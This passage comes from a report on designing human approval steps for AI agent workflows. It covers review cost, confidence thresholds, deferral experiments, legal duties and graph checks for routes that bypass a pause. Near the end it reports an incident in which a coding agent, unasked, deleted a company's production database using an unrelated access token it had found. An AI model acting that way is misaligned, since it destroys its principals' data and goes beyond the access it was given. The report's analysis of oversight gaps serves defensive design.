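| 500 dollars | 90% | 9.00 dollars | 6.98 dollars | Yes, narrowly |
| 500 dollars | 13.6% | 1.36 dollars | 6.98 dollars | No |

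When the stakes are high enough, even poor reviewers are worth having, although those with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent miss more than 86 of every 100 wrong actions. For medium stakes, whether review is worthwhile depends on the catch rate, which few companies have measured.

Solving the rule for *L* gives the amount at which a conditional pause should start: *L* = (*c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V*) / (*p* × *r*). *L* is about 388 dollars with good reviewers and about 2,566 dollars with poor ones. A company that sets its limit at 500 dollars because it assumes reviewers catch nearly everything may therefore pay for many useless reviews.

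By this rule, pausing every 80-dollar refund for review is probably a mistake. At an error rate of 2 per cent, good reviewers would prevent a loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × 80 = 1.44 dollars per refund, at a cost of 6.98 dollars. Using a quick 50-cent review would reduce the total cost to 1.48 dollars, still slightly more than the loss prevented. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the quick review would be worthwhile, because it would prevent a loss of 3.60 dollars at a cost of 1.45. A shop could review every refund for a few weeks to learn its error rate, and then set a limit.

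Delay can matter more than any other factor. If a website outage costs 100 dollars a minute and the reviewer takes five minutes to answer, *c* rises from 6 to 506 dollars. Even with good reviewers, the pause is then worthwhile only for actions that could do more than about 28,000 dollars of damage, so an agent should need approval to erase a server but not to restart one.

Reviewers' time can also cost more than the software. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter to Singapore's *The Business Times*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate for a bank's customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the costs that grow with use, and running the language model made up 20 to 25 per cent. The estimate is second-hand and covers a single case, and Pan expects the figures to differ elsewhere. If they are typical, though,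 cheaper models will do little to reduce the cost of a workflow that pauses often.

The rule has some limits that matter in practice:

- It treats each pause separately, but reviewers have only so much attention. Suppose a company reviews 100 large payments a day and then adds 900 small actions to the same queue. If the catch rate on the large payments falls from 90 to 80 per cent, the company loses another 0.02 × 0.1 × 5,000 = 10 dollars on each of them, or 1,000 dollars a day, in addition to the cost of the new reviews.
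- It works with averages. A company that one bad transfer would bankrupt should pause well before the average says so.
- *L* has to include losses that fall on other people. An employer that counts only its own legal costs will set *L* far too low for a wrongful dismissal.
- It compares a pause with doing nothing, when there may be a cheaper safeguard. Backups turn a deletion into a reversible action, and a cap on refunds limits the loss. Either can reduce *L* so much that the pause is no longer worthwhile.

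The calculation also leaves out edits. If a reviewer corrects a refund from 80 dollars to 50, the error is prevented and the customer still gets the refund, so a pause that allows edits is worth somewhat more than the rule implies.

### How often builders include a human step

Public n8n templates rarely include a planned pause. Tang and colleagues collected 6,003 templates, each with at least one language-model component and at least two working nodes, and removed the duplicates. n8n stores a workflow as a file that lists its nodes, settings and connections, so the researchers could trace the routes through each one without running it.

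Their program started at each language-model node and followed the connections for up to six steps, looking for a node that acts on an outside service, for example by sending an email. It then looked between the two for signs of human control, either dedicated approval nodes or explicit phrases such as "wait for approval". The word "review" in a node's name wasn't enough, because it might only describe the content.

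| Between the language model and the outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checks, filters or branches, but no person | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Neither a check nor a person | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| A person, on at least one route | 167 | 2.78% |
| No route to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable language-model node | 372 | 6.20% |

The 167 make up 3.9 per cent of the 4,268 workflows in which the model's output can reach an outside action, which is a fairer base. Of all the templates, 1,829 had some built-in error handling, such as automatic retries. Template authors evidently plan for a step that crashes about eleven times as often as they plan for a person to catch a step that runs smoothly but does the wrong thing.

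The count of 167 could be too high or too low. The program labelled a workflow as human-controlled if even one route passed through an approval, so some of these workflows may have other routes that avoid it. The program would also miss an approval with an unusual name. Tang and colleagues checked 200 workflows by hand and report that the program had captured their routes correctly, but they give no error rate. If those 200 had the same mix as the whole collection, only about six of them contained an approval.

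The other 96 per cent are not necessarily reckless. "Outside action" covers messages, storage and databases, so it can include adding a row to a spreadsheet or posting a summary in the author's own Slack channel. Few of these actions would justify a 6-dollar review. Some workflows also leave the decision to a person without an approval node. One Gmail template saves the model's replies as drafts, which a person then has to send.

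The files describe only how workflows were designed, so they can't show whether anyone answered the approval requests, how many proposals reviewers rejected, or whether a company that copied a template added its own approval step. Public templates are often tutorials and demonstrations, and companies keep many of their real workflows private. The study is therefore good evidence that approval steps are uncommon in the workflows people share, but much weaker evidence of how common they are in banks or hospitals.

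### Where the law requires a person

In some fields, the law rather than the cost rule determines whether a workflow must pause. People often confuse two kinds of legal duty. A duty to *allow oversight* means that someone must be able to watch a system, overrule it and stop it. A duty to *approve each action* means that a person must agree before each action happens, and only this duty requires something like a pause node.

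The EU's AI Act mostly imposes the first kind. The current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or similar control. A control room with trained staff and a working stop button could meet these requirements without any planned pauses.

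Paragraph 5 of the article is the exception, covering remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. In a workflow graph, this means a pause that needs two answers, preferably with the first hidden from the second reviewer. The two-person rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

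None of this applies yet. All the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

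California has gone further for decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Its new law on automated workplace decisions, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files, work samples and witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. In the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it the first such law in the country.

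This duty applies to each decision, and clicking "approve" on a summary won't fulfil it. In the expense-fraud case from the policy-review workflow described earlier, the reviewer's screen showed no evidence of what the employee did, so the reviewer would have nothing to corroborate a dismissal with. An employer that wanted to base dismissals on such a workflow would have to add the expense records and the employee's account to the pause, as well as a route that ends the case when the evidence doesn't support the allegation.

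The law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer might claim that a manager made the decision and the software only helped. But once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is only 500 dollars per violation, but the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also seek punitive damages and legal fees in court. The law exempts some federal aircraft and defence work, as well as certain union agreements that explicitly waive it.

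On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework for finance firms called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. It covers what an agent may do, how to assess a proposed action before it runs, and what records to keep. MAS developed it with banks and technology firms, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). The framework isn't regulatory guidance and doesn't set supervisory expectations, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026).

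Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework covers agents that can initiate payments, submit trading orders and approve credit, and that it includes ways to trigger human review before an action runs. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, the framework starts from the premise that agents increasingly act too fast for people to intervene, so firms need automatic safeguards that keep agents within set limits. A bank that follows this approach would let most actions run under fixed rules and send only selected ones to a person. The bank would have to choose which ones, and an obvious first choice is a large transfer to a new recipient, one of Pan's examples.

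## Can a model's confidence decide when to stop?

The cost rule used a single error rate, *p*, for all of a company's actions. If software could estimate *p* for each case, reviewers would only have to see the doubtful ones. The refund workflow could send a muddled claim to an employee and pay a clear one at once, even if both were for 300 dollars. This is a conditional pause with a confidence score as its test. It can work reasonably well when a mistake costs little, but costly mistakes require a score more accurate than most companies can verify.

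### Where a confidence score comes from

Suppose node 3 of the refund workflow proposes 80 dollars. The shop can attach a score to that proposal in four ways:

| Source of the score | How it works | Extra cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Software reads how probable each piece of the answer was, according to the model | Almost none, if the provider releases the probabilities | Wrong answers that the model produces with high probability |
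| Stated confidence | The prompt asks the model for a number from 0 to 100 | A few more words of output | Much the same errors, and the numbers tend to be too high |
| Agreement among samples | The model answers ten times, and software counts how often it proposes 80 dollars | Ten times the model's cost | A mistake that recurs in every sample |
| Separate checker | A second model or plain code examines the proposal | One more model call, or almost nothing for code | Facts the checker has no access to, and errors it shares with the first model |

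A confidence score calculated by multiplying token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, even if the longer answer is no riskier. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 have a product of 0.68 but a geometric average of 0.88. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey that includes some experiments, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn that averaging reduces this problem without removing it.

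Stated confidence is the easiest score to get because it needs only the model's text. According to the survey, models tend to give high, round numbers, and their answers can shift towards what the user seems to want. Lin and colleagues also tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that confidence estimates from the agents' own responses didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

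Measuring agreement among samples requires a rule for when two answers count as the same. The rule is easy to write for a refund amount but harder for other actions. Two different database queries can return the same result, and the same request sent twice can have different effects if something changes in between.

A checker can also be a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether its answer is right. Probes need little enough computation to run at every step, but they require access to the model's internal activity, which most commercial providers don't give. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions also works for actions in long runs.

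None of these scores shows why the model is uncertain. A score of 70 per cent can result from an ambiguous message from the customer or from a missing fact about the shop's rules. The workflow should ask the customer to clarify an ambiguous message, but it should look up a missing fact or ask an employee.

### Calibration in numbers

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the actual share of correct answers. Of all the proposals with a confidence of 90 per cent, 90 per cent should be right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 refund proposals:

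| Confidence | Proposals | Correct | Actual share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 570 | 95% | 4 points |
| 70% | 400 | 280 | 70% | 0 points |

The usual summary, the *expected calibration error*, is the average gap weighted by the number of proposals, here 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4 points. Even with this small average gap, a shop that pays the 600 confident proposals without review expects 6 errors and gets 30.

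Besides being calibrated, a confidence score has to rank right answers above wrong ones. The model in the example is right 850 times out of 1,000, so a score of 85 per cent on every proposal would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which ones to review. Researchers measure ranking with the *AUROC*, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Random scores get 0.5, a perfect ranking gets 1 and the example gets about 0.74.

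The way a developer obtains a confidence score can greatly affect its calibration. In *LoMASA*, Liu and Du (2026) describe a sales assistant that decides whether to accept changed terms on a price quote. They gave the model multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option. The calibration error was 1.6 points with this method, compared with 12.5 points when the same model stated its confidence as a number. This result covers only one model on one task, but where a provider releases token probabilities, developers should try them before asking the model to state its confidence.

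A developer can also correct a badly calibrated score by fitting it to past cases with known outcomes. The correction holds only as long as new cases resemble the old ones, and the later steps of a long run may not.

### From the cost rule to a threshold

If reviewers never reject a correct proposal, the cost rule says that a pause pays when *p* × *r* × *L* > *c*. Dividing by *r* × *L* gives the chance of error above which the workflow should pause:

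***p* > *c* / (*r* × *L*).**

The workflow can skip the review only if its confidence, 1 − *p*, is at least 1 − *c* / (*r* × *L*). With a 6-dollar review and reviewers who stop 90 per cent of wrong actions, the thresholds are:

| Loss from a wrong action | Highest acceptable chance of error | Confidence needed to skip the review |
|---|---|---|
| 80 dollars | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| 500 dollars | 1.33% | 98.7% |
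| 5,000 dollars | 0.133% | 99.87% |

No single threshold suits both of the larger amounts. If the workflow uses 98.7 per cent for every payment, a 5,000-dollar payment that scores 99 per cent skips review. That saves 6 dollars but adds an average loss of 0.01 × 0.9 × 5,000 = 45 dollars. If the workflow uses 99.87 per cent instead, a 500-dollar payment with the same score goes to a reviewer, and the review costs 6 dollars to prevent an average loss of 4.50 dollars. The workflow therefore has to calculate the threshold from the amount at stake in each case.

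With reviewers who stop only 13.6 per cent of wrong actions, the 500-dollar threshold drops to 91.2 per cent.

Liu and Du set their thresholds differently, using a common method that is easy to misread. On practice data, they looked for the lowest score at which the decisions left to the model had a combined error rate of at most 10 per cent. For decisions on whether to accept a quote, this was 0.739. If the score is calibrated, a decision right at that threshold has about a 26 per cent chance of being wrong, but the easy cases bring the average down to 10 per cent. The cost rule applies to each case, so a company that uses it should look at the chance of error near the threshold, not the group average.

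### Why a high threshold is hard to verify

A company that lets 5,000-dollar payments through at 99.87 per cent confidence needs evidence that the error rate among them really is below 0.133 per cent. Let *e* be the highest acceptable error rate. If the true rate were *e*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases would be (1 − *e*)^*n*. To rule out a rate that high at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this chance has to be 5 per cent or less, which takes about 3 / *e* cases. For the 5,000-dollar payments, that is

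3 / 0.00133 ≈ 2,250 cases without a single error.

If one error turns up, the company needs about 3,560 cases in total. The 500-dollar threshold requires a tenth as many error-free cases, about 225.

All 2,250 must be payments that the workflow would exempt from review, and someone has to establish the right answer for each. If these reviewers catch only 90 per cent of errors, the number needed rises to 2,500. A company that makes ten such payments per working day would need most of a year to collect enough, and it may well change the model or the prompt before then. The old results would then be weak evidence about the new system.

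Liu and Du's better score has an error of 1.6 points, which is good by ordinary standards but twelve times the total error allowed for a $5,000 payment.

Researchers have demonstrated statistical guarantees, but so far only at much lower levels. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, test candidate thresholds on whole runs and keep only those that pass. The chosen threshold then has at least a 90 per cent probability of keeping the average success rate above a set floor and the share of deferred steps below a set limit. In their programming test, they set the floor at 69 per cent and had about 150 tasks for calibration, far too few for any method to certify 99.87 per cent. The guarantee also assumes that future tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks, but a fraudster has an incentive to submit tasks that differ from them.

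When the possible loss is large, it's therefore often better to pause every time. Skipping a review saves at most 6 dollars. If the company believes the model's confident cases are wrong 0.1 per cent of the time but the true rate is 1 per cent, each skipped review on a 5,000-dollar payment gives up 45 dollars of protection. A company that can't tell these two rates apart gains little by skipping reviews, unless delay makes them expensive.

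### Errors over many steps

Small error rates add up over a long run. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error and the steps are independent, a 20-step run has an 18 per cent chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99^20), and a 100-step run has a 63 per cent chance.

Real steps are rarely independent, so multiplying their scores can give the wrong score for the run even if each score is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time and is correctly scored at 50 per cent, so multiplying gives 25 per cent for the run. But the run succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

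In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, a step was more likely to succeed if the earlier ones had, so multiplying the steps' actual success rates made long runs look less reliable than they were. Overconfident scores have the opposite effect, making runs look more reliable than they are. On short chains of questions, overconfidence had the larger effect.

The harm from an irreversible error depends partly on when it happens. Suppose an agent moving customer records to a new database deletes the old copy at step 3, then finds at step 15 that the new one is incomplete. A low confidence score at step 15 may be accurate, but it comes too late for the best remedy, which was to keep the old copy.

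### Learning to defer

A doubtful case is only worth passing on if the recipient is likely to do better. *Learning to defer* builds this into the training of the system. In the form that Lin and colleagues give, with the symbols changed slightly, training minimises the average of

(1 − *d*(x)) × loss(*f*(x), y) + *d*(x) × (loss(*m*(x), y) + *c*).

Here x is the case and y the right answer, *f*(x) is the model's answer, and *m*(x) is the answer of an expert, either a person or another model. The deferral rule *d*(x) is 1 if the system passes the case to the expert and 0 if it doesn't, and *c* is the penalty for asking. Training adjusts *f* and *d* together. Under the best rule, the system defers whenever the model's expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus *c*. So even when the model is very uncertain about a case, the system doesn't defer if the expert would be just as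 uncertain.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out when to defer to an expert who starts from scratch and is right with probability *q*. Once the model's answer is ready, the system should defer if the model's confidence is below *q* − *c* / *L*. With *q* = 0.9, a cost *c* of 6 dollars and a loss *L* of 5,000 dollars, the threshold is 89.9 per cent, far below the 99.87 per cent for the reviewer in the cost rule. The expert's threshold is lower because the expert gets 10 per cent of cases wrong, including some that the model had right. The reviewer stops 90 per cent of wrong proposals and approves all the right ones, so can only improve the result. If an employee ignores the proposal and redoes the work, the company should use the lower threshold.

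In a run with many steps, the system has to decide at each one whether to ask now or continue. Lin and colleagues express the choice through the *intervention advantage*, an idea they adopt from earlier work. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *U* the value of the final result:

*A*(*h*) = E[*U* | intervene now, *h*] − E[*U* | continue, *h*].

E is the average over everything that could happen next. Asking is worthwhile when *A*(*h*) exceeds the cost of asking. Because the agent can still ask later if it continues, this is an *optimal stopping* problem, a choice of when to stop collecting information and act.

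In the database example, using invented figures, there is a 4 per cent chance that the new copy is incomplete, which would cost 5,000 dollars. An expert who charges 6 dollars can prevent the whole loss before the deletion but only half of it afterwards. Asking the expert immediately costs 6 dollars. Waiting for an automatic check after the deletion costs an average of 0.04 × (6 + 2,500), or about 100 dollars. If the developer moves the check ahead of the deletion, waiting costs an average of 0.04 × 6 = 0.24 dollars, because the agent calls the expert only when something is wrong.

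Waiting is usually sensible as long as the steps are harmless. Shaikh simulated a model that could hand a question to a stronger one at any point while writing its answer. A rule that compared asking immediately with never asking handed over 68 per cent of the questions, and 93.4 per cent of the final answers were correct. A rule that included the option of asking later handed over 40 per cent, and 96.0 per cent of the final answers were correct.

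### What the deferral experiments measured

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, paired a small, cheap model with a large, expensive one on ALFWorld. The small model proposed each action. If the average probability of its tokens was too low, the large model chose the action instead. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold on 100 practice runs, aiming for five deferrals per run, and then tested 400 runs of up to 50 steps. With Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, they got these results:

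| Who chose the actions | Runs that succeeded | Cost of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 68.3% | About 9 dollars |
| Small model, with random steps deferred | 77.0% | About 14 dollars |
| Small model, with uncertain steps deferred | 80.8% | About 16 dollars |
| Large model only | 78.3% | About 45 dollars |

Deferring about 15 per cent of the steps matched the large model at roughly a third of its cost. But random deferral produced about 70 per cent of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from consulting a better model rather than from choosing which steps to defer. The 3.8-point lead over random deferral isn't much larger than the uncertainty in the two figures, although Piatrashyn and colleagues report a lead for every pair of models they tried.

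A pause triggered by a confidence score may come too late to prevent an irreversible mistake. On ALFWorld, the uncertain steps came mostly late in the runs, when the small model had already gone some way down a wrong path.

Shaikh also tested real models, on 257 short programming tasks. A small model wrote the program while software tracked its token probabilities, and a larger model took over when the estimated chance of success fell below 50 per cent. The small model alone solved 62.3 per cent of the tasks, the large model alone 80.9 per cent, and the two together 74.7 per cent. The large model took over on 37 per cent of tasks, on average less than a third of the way through the answer. Together the models generated about as much text as the small model did alone, but this comparison leaves out the extra computing the large model needs for each word. The test covers only one pair of models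 and one run.

Both experiments defer to a stronger model, so a designer can use them to judge whether a score picks out the right moments to ask. In ReDAct, this token score ranked a correct step above an incorrect one 68 per cent of the time, with GPT-5.2 judging which steps were correct. Shaikh's score reached 76 per cent for whole tasks. A pause node could use either score, with similar strengths and weaknesses. The experiments don't show what happens after the pause. A large model answers in seconds and works out its own solution, whereas an employee may take days to answer and sees the model's proposal first, which can influence the decision.

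LoMASA, Liu and Du's sales assistant, is closer to a pause node because it defers to people. Plain code first checks the quote. If the discount is above 8 per cent or the profit margin below 5 per cent, the decision goes to a manager whatever the model's score. Otherwise a fast model decides. If it's unsure, a slower model tries, and if that one is also unsure, a salesperson decides. Liu and Du ran 1,512 decisions:

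- 643 (42.5 per cent) went to the manager under the fixed rules.
- 574 (38.0 per cent) went through automatically.
- 295 (19.5 per cent) went to the salesperson.

In the automatic decisions, the assistant was right about whether to accept the quote 89.4 per cent of the time, as often as a simple pricing rule with no model. However, it accepted fewer deals whose margin fell below 5 per cent the next day, 15 compared with 26 for the rule.

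The customers, salesperson and manager were simulated or hypothetical. Liu and Du counted the decisions that would have reached a person, but nobody made them, so the experiment estimates the workload but not the quality of the reviews. Whether a quote was right also depended on the next day's costs, which weren't available to the model. A real salesperson may not know them either, in which case deferring to that person adds work without improving the decision.

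### When the model is confidently wrong

The main objection to confidence-based pauses is that some wrong proposals get high confidence scores, much as the misread supplier invoice could pass every check. Raising the threshold sends more correct proposals to reviewers but still misses a wrong one that scores 99.9 per cent.

Shaikh's simulation shows how this can go unnoticed. In one version, 30 per cent of the small model's wrong answers produced the same signals as right ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent, and the share of questions the system handed over fell from 47 to 37 per cent. A manager who tracked only the number of handovers would have thought the model was improving.

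Farzaneh and Simeone report that a model that keeps reasoning after settling on a poor action can become more confident in it, until its confidence score is too high to trigger a deferral. Their system stops the reasoning once the model's choice has stabilised, and only then measures confidence. In three of their tests, this also cut reasoning by 43 to 65 per cent compared with deferral alone.

Random checks can at least show how common confident errors are. The system in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely help is to improve an answer and always asks for it above a threshold. Below the threshold, it still asks in a small, random share of cases, because otherwise it couldn't detect when it had missed useful help. If a shop checks a random 5 per cent of its confident refunds, each error it finds represents about 20 among all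 of them. In tests on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics, the system asked for help far less often than a model that decided for itself when to ask, and missed useful help no more often.

Random checks are slow when errors are rare. A company that checks a random 5 per cent of the payments its model is confident about would need 45,000 such payments to collect the 2,250 error-free cases required for a 5,000-dollar payment.

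Another option is an independent checker, and Shaikh suggests comparing the answers of different models. This helps more when the models make different mistakes. In his programming test, the large model failed 19 per cent of all tasks but 44 per cent of those the small model had failed (43 of 97). If their errors had been independent, both would have failed about 19 tasks instead of 43. The two models came from the same family, so the errors of models from different companies might overlap less. LoMASA's slower model was no better as a second opinion, because it chose the same option as the fast model in all 53 sampled decisions that the fast model had made on its own.

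Plain code can be more independent than a second model when there is something definite to check. Software can run a program against tests, or confirm that a refund doesn't exceed the price paid and that the customer hasn't already received one. LoMASA's code compares every number in an outgoing message with the figures it has calculated. These checks can't establish whether a customer's story is true. *Classifiers*, models trained to judge proposed actions, can also make errors with high confidence.

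It is more dependable to base some limits on the action, whatever the confidence score. In LoMASA, a 10 per cent discount always goes to the manager, however confident the model is. By design, the assistant also never automatically accepted a deal whose margin was already below 5 per cent. But fixed limits catch only the dangers that someone foresaw. In 49 cases that no fixed rule covered, the margin fell below 5 per cent the next day. Using the confidence scores as well sent 34 of these to a person and missed 15, but it also led to 90 unnecessary referrals to the manager.

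These results favour using both, but a score may only add a pause, never cancel one that the action requires. The refund shop could pause on every refund above 388 dollars, the limit that the cost rule gave for good reviewers. For smaller refunds, it could pause when the score falls below a threshold that depends on the amount. For a 300-dollar refund, the threshold is 97.8 per cent, which the shop could test with about 135 error-free cases.

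## How can a designer ensure that no route avoids the pause?

A pause before every $5,000 payment only helps if the run can't reach the payment some other way. Every path from START to an irreversible action must therefore pass through a suitable pause node. In graph theory, one node *dominates* another if every path from the start to the second node goes through the first. In the refund workflow, the pause (node 4) dominates the payment (node 5) because the only edge into the payment comes from the pause.

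### A retry edge that skips the employee

Suppose the payment provider sometimes rejects an approved refund because of a temporary fault, and the customer writes in again a week later, which starts a new run. An employee has already approved the refund, so a developer decides that it doesn't need a second approval and changes the edge after node 3. If the order has a failed payment on record, the run now goes straight to node 5. Otherwise it goes to node 4 as before.

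Node 3 proposes a new amount in the new run. If the model proposed 80 dollars the first time and interprets the second message as a claim for 180, the shop pays 180 dollars without any employee having seen that amount.

A simple test finds the mistake. Delete the pause node from the drawing and check whether START still leads to the payment:

| Version of the graph | Nodes within reach once node 4 is gone | Result |
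|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3 | Pass |
| With the retry edge | 1, 2, 3, 5 | Fail, through START → 1 → 2 → 3 → 5 |
| Repaired | 1, 2, 3 | Pass |

To repair the workflow, the developer makes the edge from node 3 always lead to node 4 again, so a customer who writes in a second time gets a second review. The developer also adds an edge from node 5 back to itself, which retries the payment within the original run after a temporary fault. A run can reach node 5 only after passing node 4, and the retry uses the same approved amount and idempotency key.

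*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates this test. The program extracts the graph from code written with LangGraph or one of three other frameworks, removes the human nodes and searches from the start node for any sensitive tool it can still reach. If it finds one, it can print the path to it. Running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges, and checking graphs of up to 5,000 nodes took less than a second.

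The path test is optional, though. Agentproof's basic check tests only whether the graph contains a human node anywhere, so a workflow that pauses before the email but not before the payment would pass. To use the path test, the developer has to list the sensitive tools, and the test doesn't cover any tool missing from the list. In LangGraph, Agentproof also identifies human nodes partly by their names, so a node called "human_review" that only writes a log entry could count as a pause.

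Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows to test the program, and 55 per cent of them broke a rule requiring a human step. They warn that this figure does not measure how common the fault is in real systems.

### When branches need different pauses

Suppose any employee may approve a refund to the customer's original card, but only a fraud specialist may approve one to a new bank account. The graph now has two pause nodes, 4a for employees and 4b for the specialist. Neither dominates the payment, because each refund passes through only one of them.

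Deleting both nodes shows whether every route has a pause, but not whether it is the right one. Suppose a developer adds an edge for holidays that sends new-account refunds to 4a when the specialist is away. The graph still passes the test with both nodes deleted. To find the fault, the designer has to test the new-account branch separately and delete only 4b. That test fails because the payment can still be reached through 4a.

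Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, write such requirements down as *path obligations*. Each one names a condition that identifies the path, the kind of pause it needs and the pause nodes that count:

| Path | Approval needed | Pauses that count |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to the original card | Any employee | 4a |
| Refund to a new bank account | Fraud specialist | 4b |

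They tested their checking program on 999 artificial graphs with 333 branching layouts. They had planted a fault in some of the graphs: a missing pause, a pause of the wrong kind, or a pause that covered only some of the routes. The program classified all 999 correctly. This result is useful because it shows that the algorithm works as intended on faults they had thought of, but it is far from showing that a real agent can't get around a pause. None of the graphs had loops. A workflow with a loop, such as the repaired refund workflow, has to be rewritten as a finite series of steps before the program can check it.

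A conditional pause needs one more precaution. If refunds up to 388 dollars don't need the employee's approval, the graph has a route around the pause by design, and a drawing of it can't show whether the condition on that edge works. The shop could split the payment into two nodes. One pays small refunds, and its code rejects anything above 388 dollars. The other pays large refunds and can be reached only through the pause. A faulty condition could then delay a refund or send it to the wrong node, but it couldn't let a large one through without approval.

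### Faults that the drawing doesn't show

A workflow can have a pause on every route and still be faulty. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, collected 861 bug reports from 13 frameworks and classed 783 of them as *workflow bugs*, mistakes in how a developer connected or set up the steps. Only about a quarter, such as a loop with no exit, were visible in the shape of the graph. The rest depended on how the steps behave. For example, two steps that run at the same time may write to the same slot in the shared state, so one value silently replaces the other.

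Their program, APSIS, examines a workflow before anyone runs it. It translates the code into a common kind of graph and adds labels for behaviour, such as which inputs a step can't do without and how each slot merges new values. It then compares the result with patterns for twelve kinds of mistake. Chen and colleagues tested it on 135 faulty workflows and the repaired version of each:

- *Recall*, the share of faulty workflows that it flagged, was 84 per cent. With only the patterns that use the graph's shape, it was 50 per cent.
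- *Precision*, the share of its warnings that were correct, was 91 per cent.

The frameworks' own checks caught none of the 135. Language models that Chen and colleagues asked to look for bugs caught 77 to 88 per cent, but they also flagged about half to two thirds of the repaired versions. APSIS flagged 8 per cent of the repaired versions.

The precision would be lower in ordinary use, because half of the test workflows were faulty by design. If only one workflow in ten had a bug and the other rates stayed the same, about 54 per cent of the warnings would be correct. The test bugs also came from the same collection of reports as the bug categories. A search of more than 40 open-source projects is better evidence. It found 36 previously unknown bugs, and maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. However, Chen and colleagues don't say how many false alarms they discarded.

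One of the six categories covers misordered human pauses and a different mistake, in which a step meant only to coordinate others has tools. Precision and recall for this category were both 89 per cent. Chen and colleagues don't give a count, but the percentages fit nine bugs, of which APSIS found eight, with one false alarm. At most nine of the 135 bugs were therefore misordered pauses, too few to show how well APSIS finds them. One more miss would have cut the category's recall to 78 per cent.

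Chen and colleagues publish two patterns for pauses, which apply only to tools in which people draw workflows on a screen. The first matches two human steps in a row with no branch between them, which forces every case through a second approval that only some need. The second matches a human step that comes before any agent has produced something to approve. Neither would flag the retry edge from node 3 to node 5, so a designer should also run the deletion test.

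APSIS found one bypass in a real project, where a workflow returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer. A bug in the project OctoBot belongs to the shared-state category but is just as dangerous for approvals. Several runs shared one slot for the thread ID, so an approval could resume the wrong run. With the same bug in the refund shop, an employee's approval of a 30-dollar claim could release someone else's 300-dollar claim.

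Some faults only appear when the workflow runs. Chen and colleagues cite one report of a second interrupt that didn't wait for the user, and another of a pause that resumed properly after "approve" but not after "edit" or "reject". So a developer should try each possible answer at least once in a test system and check that no money moves after a rejection.

### The agent that found a token

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

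1. Cursor, a coding tool running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when a credential didn't match.
2. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains.
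4. It sent Railway a single delete command. The token was valid, so Railway carried out the command without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the production data and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Railway recovered the data a few days later, as Crane confirmed in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware.

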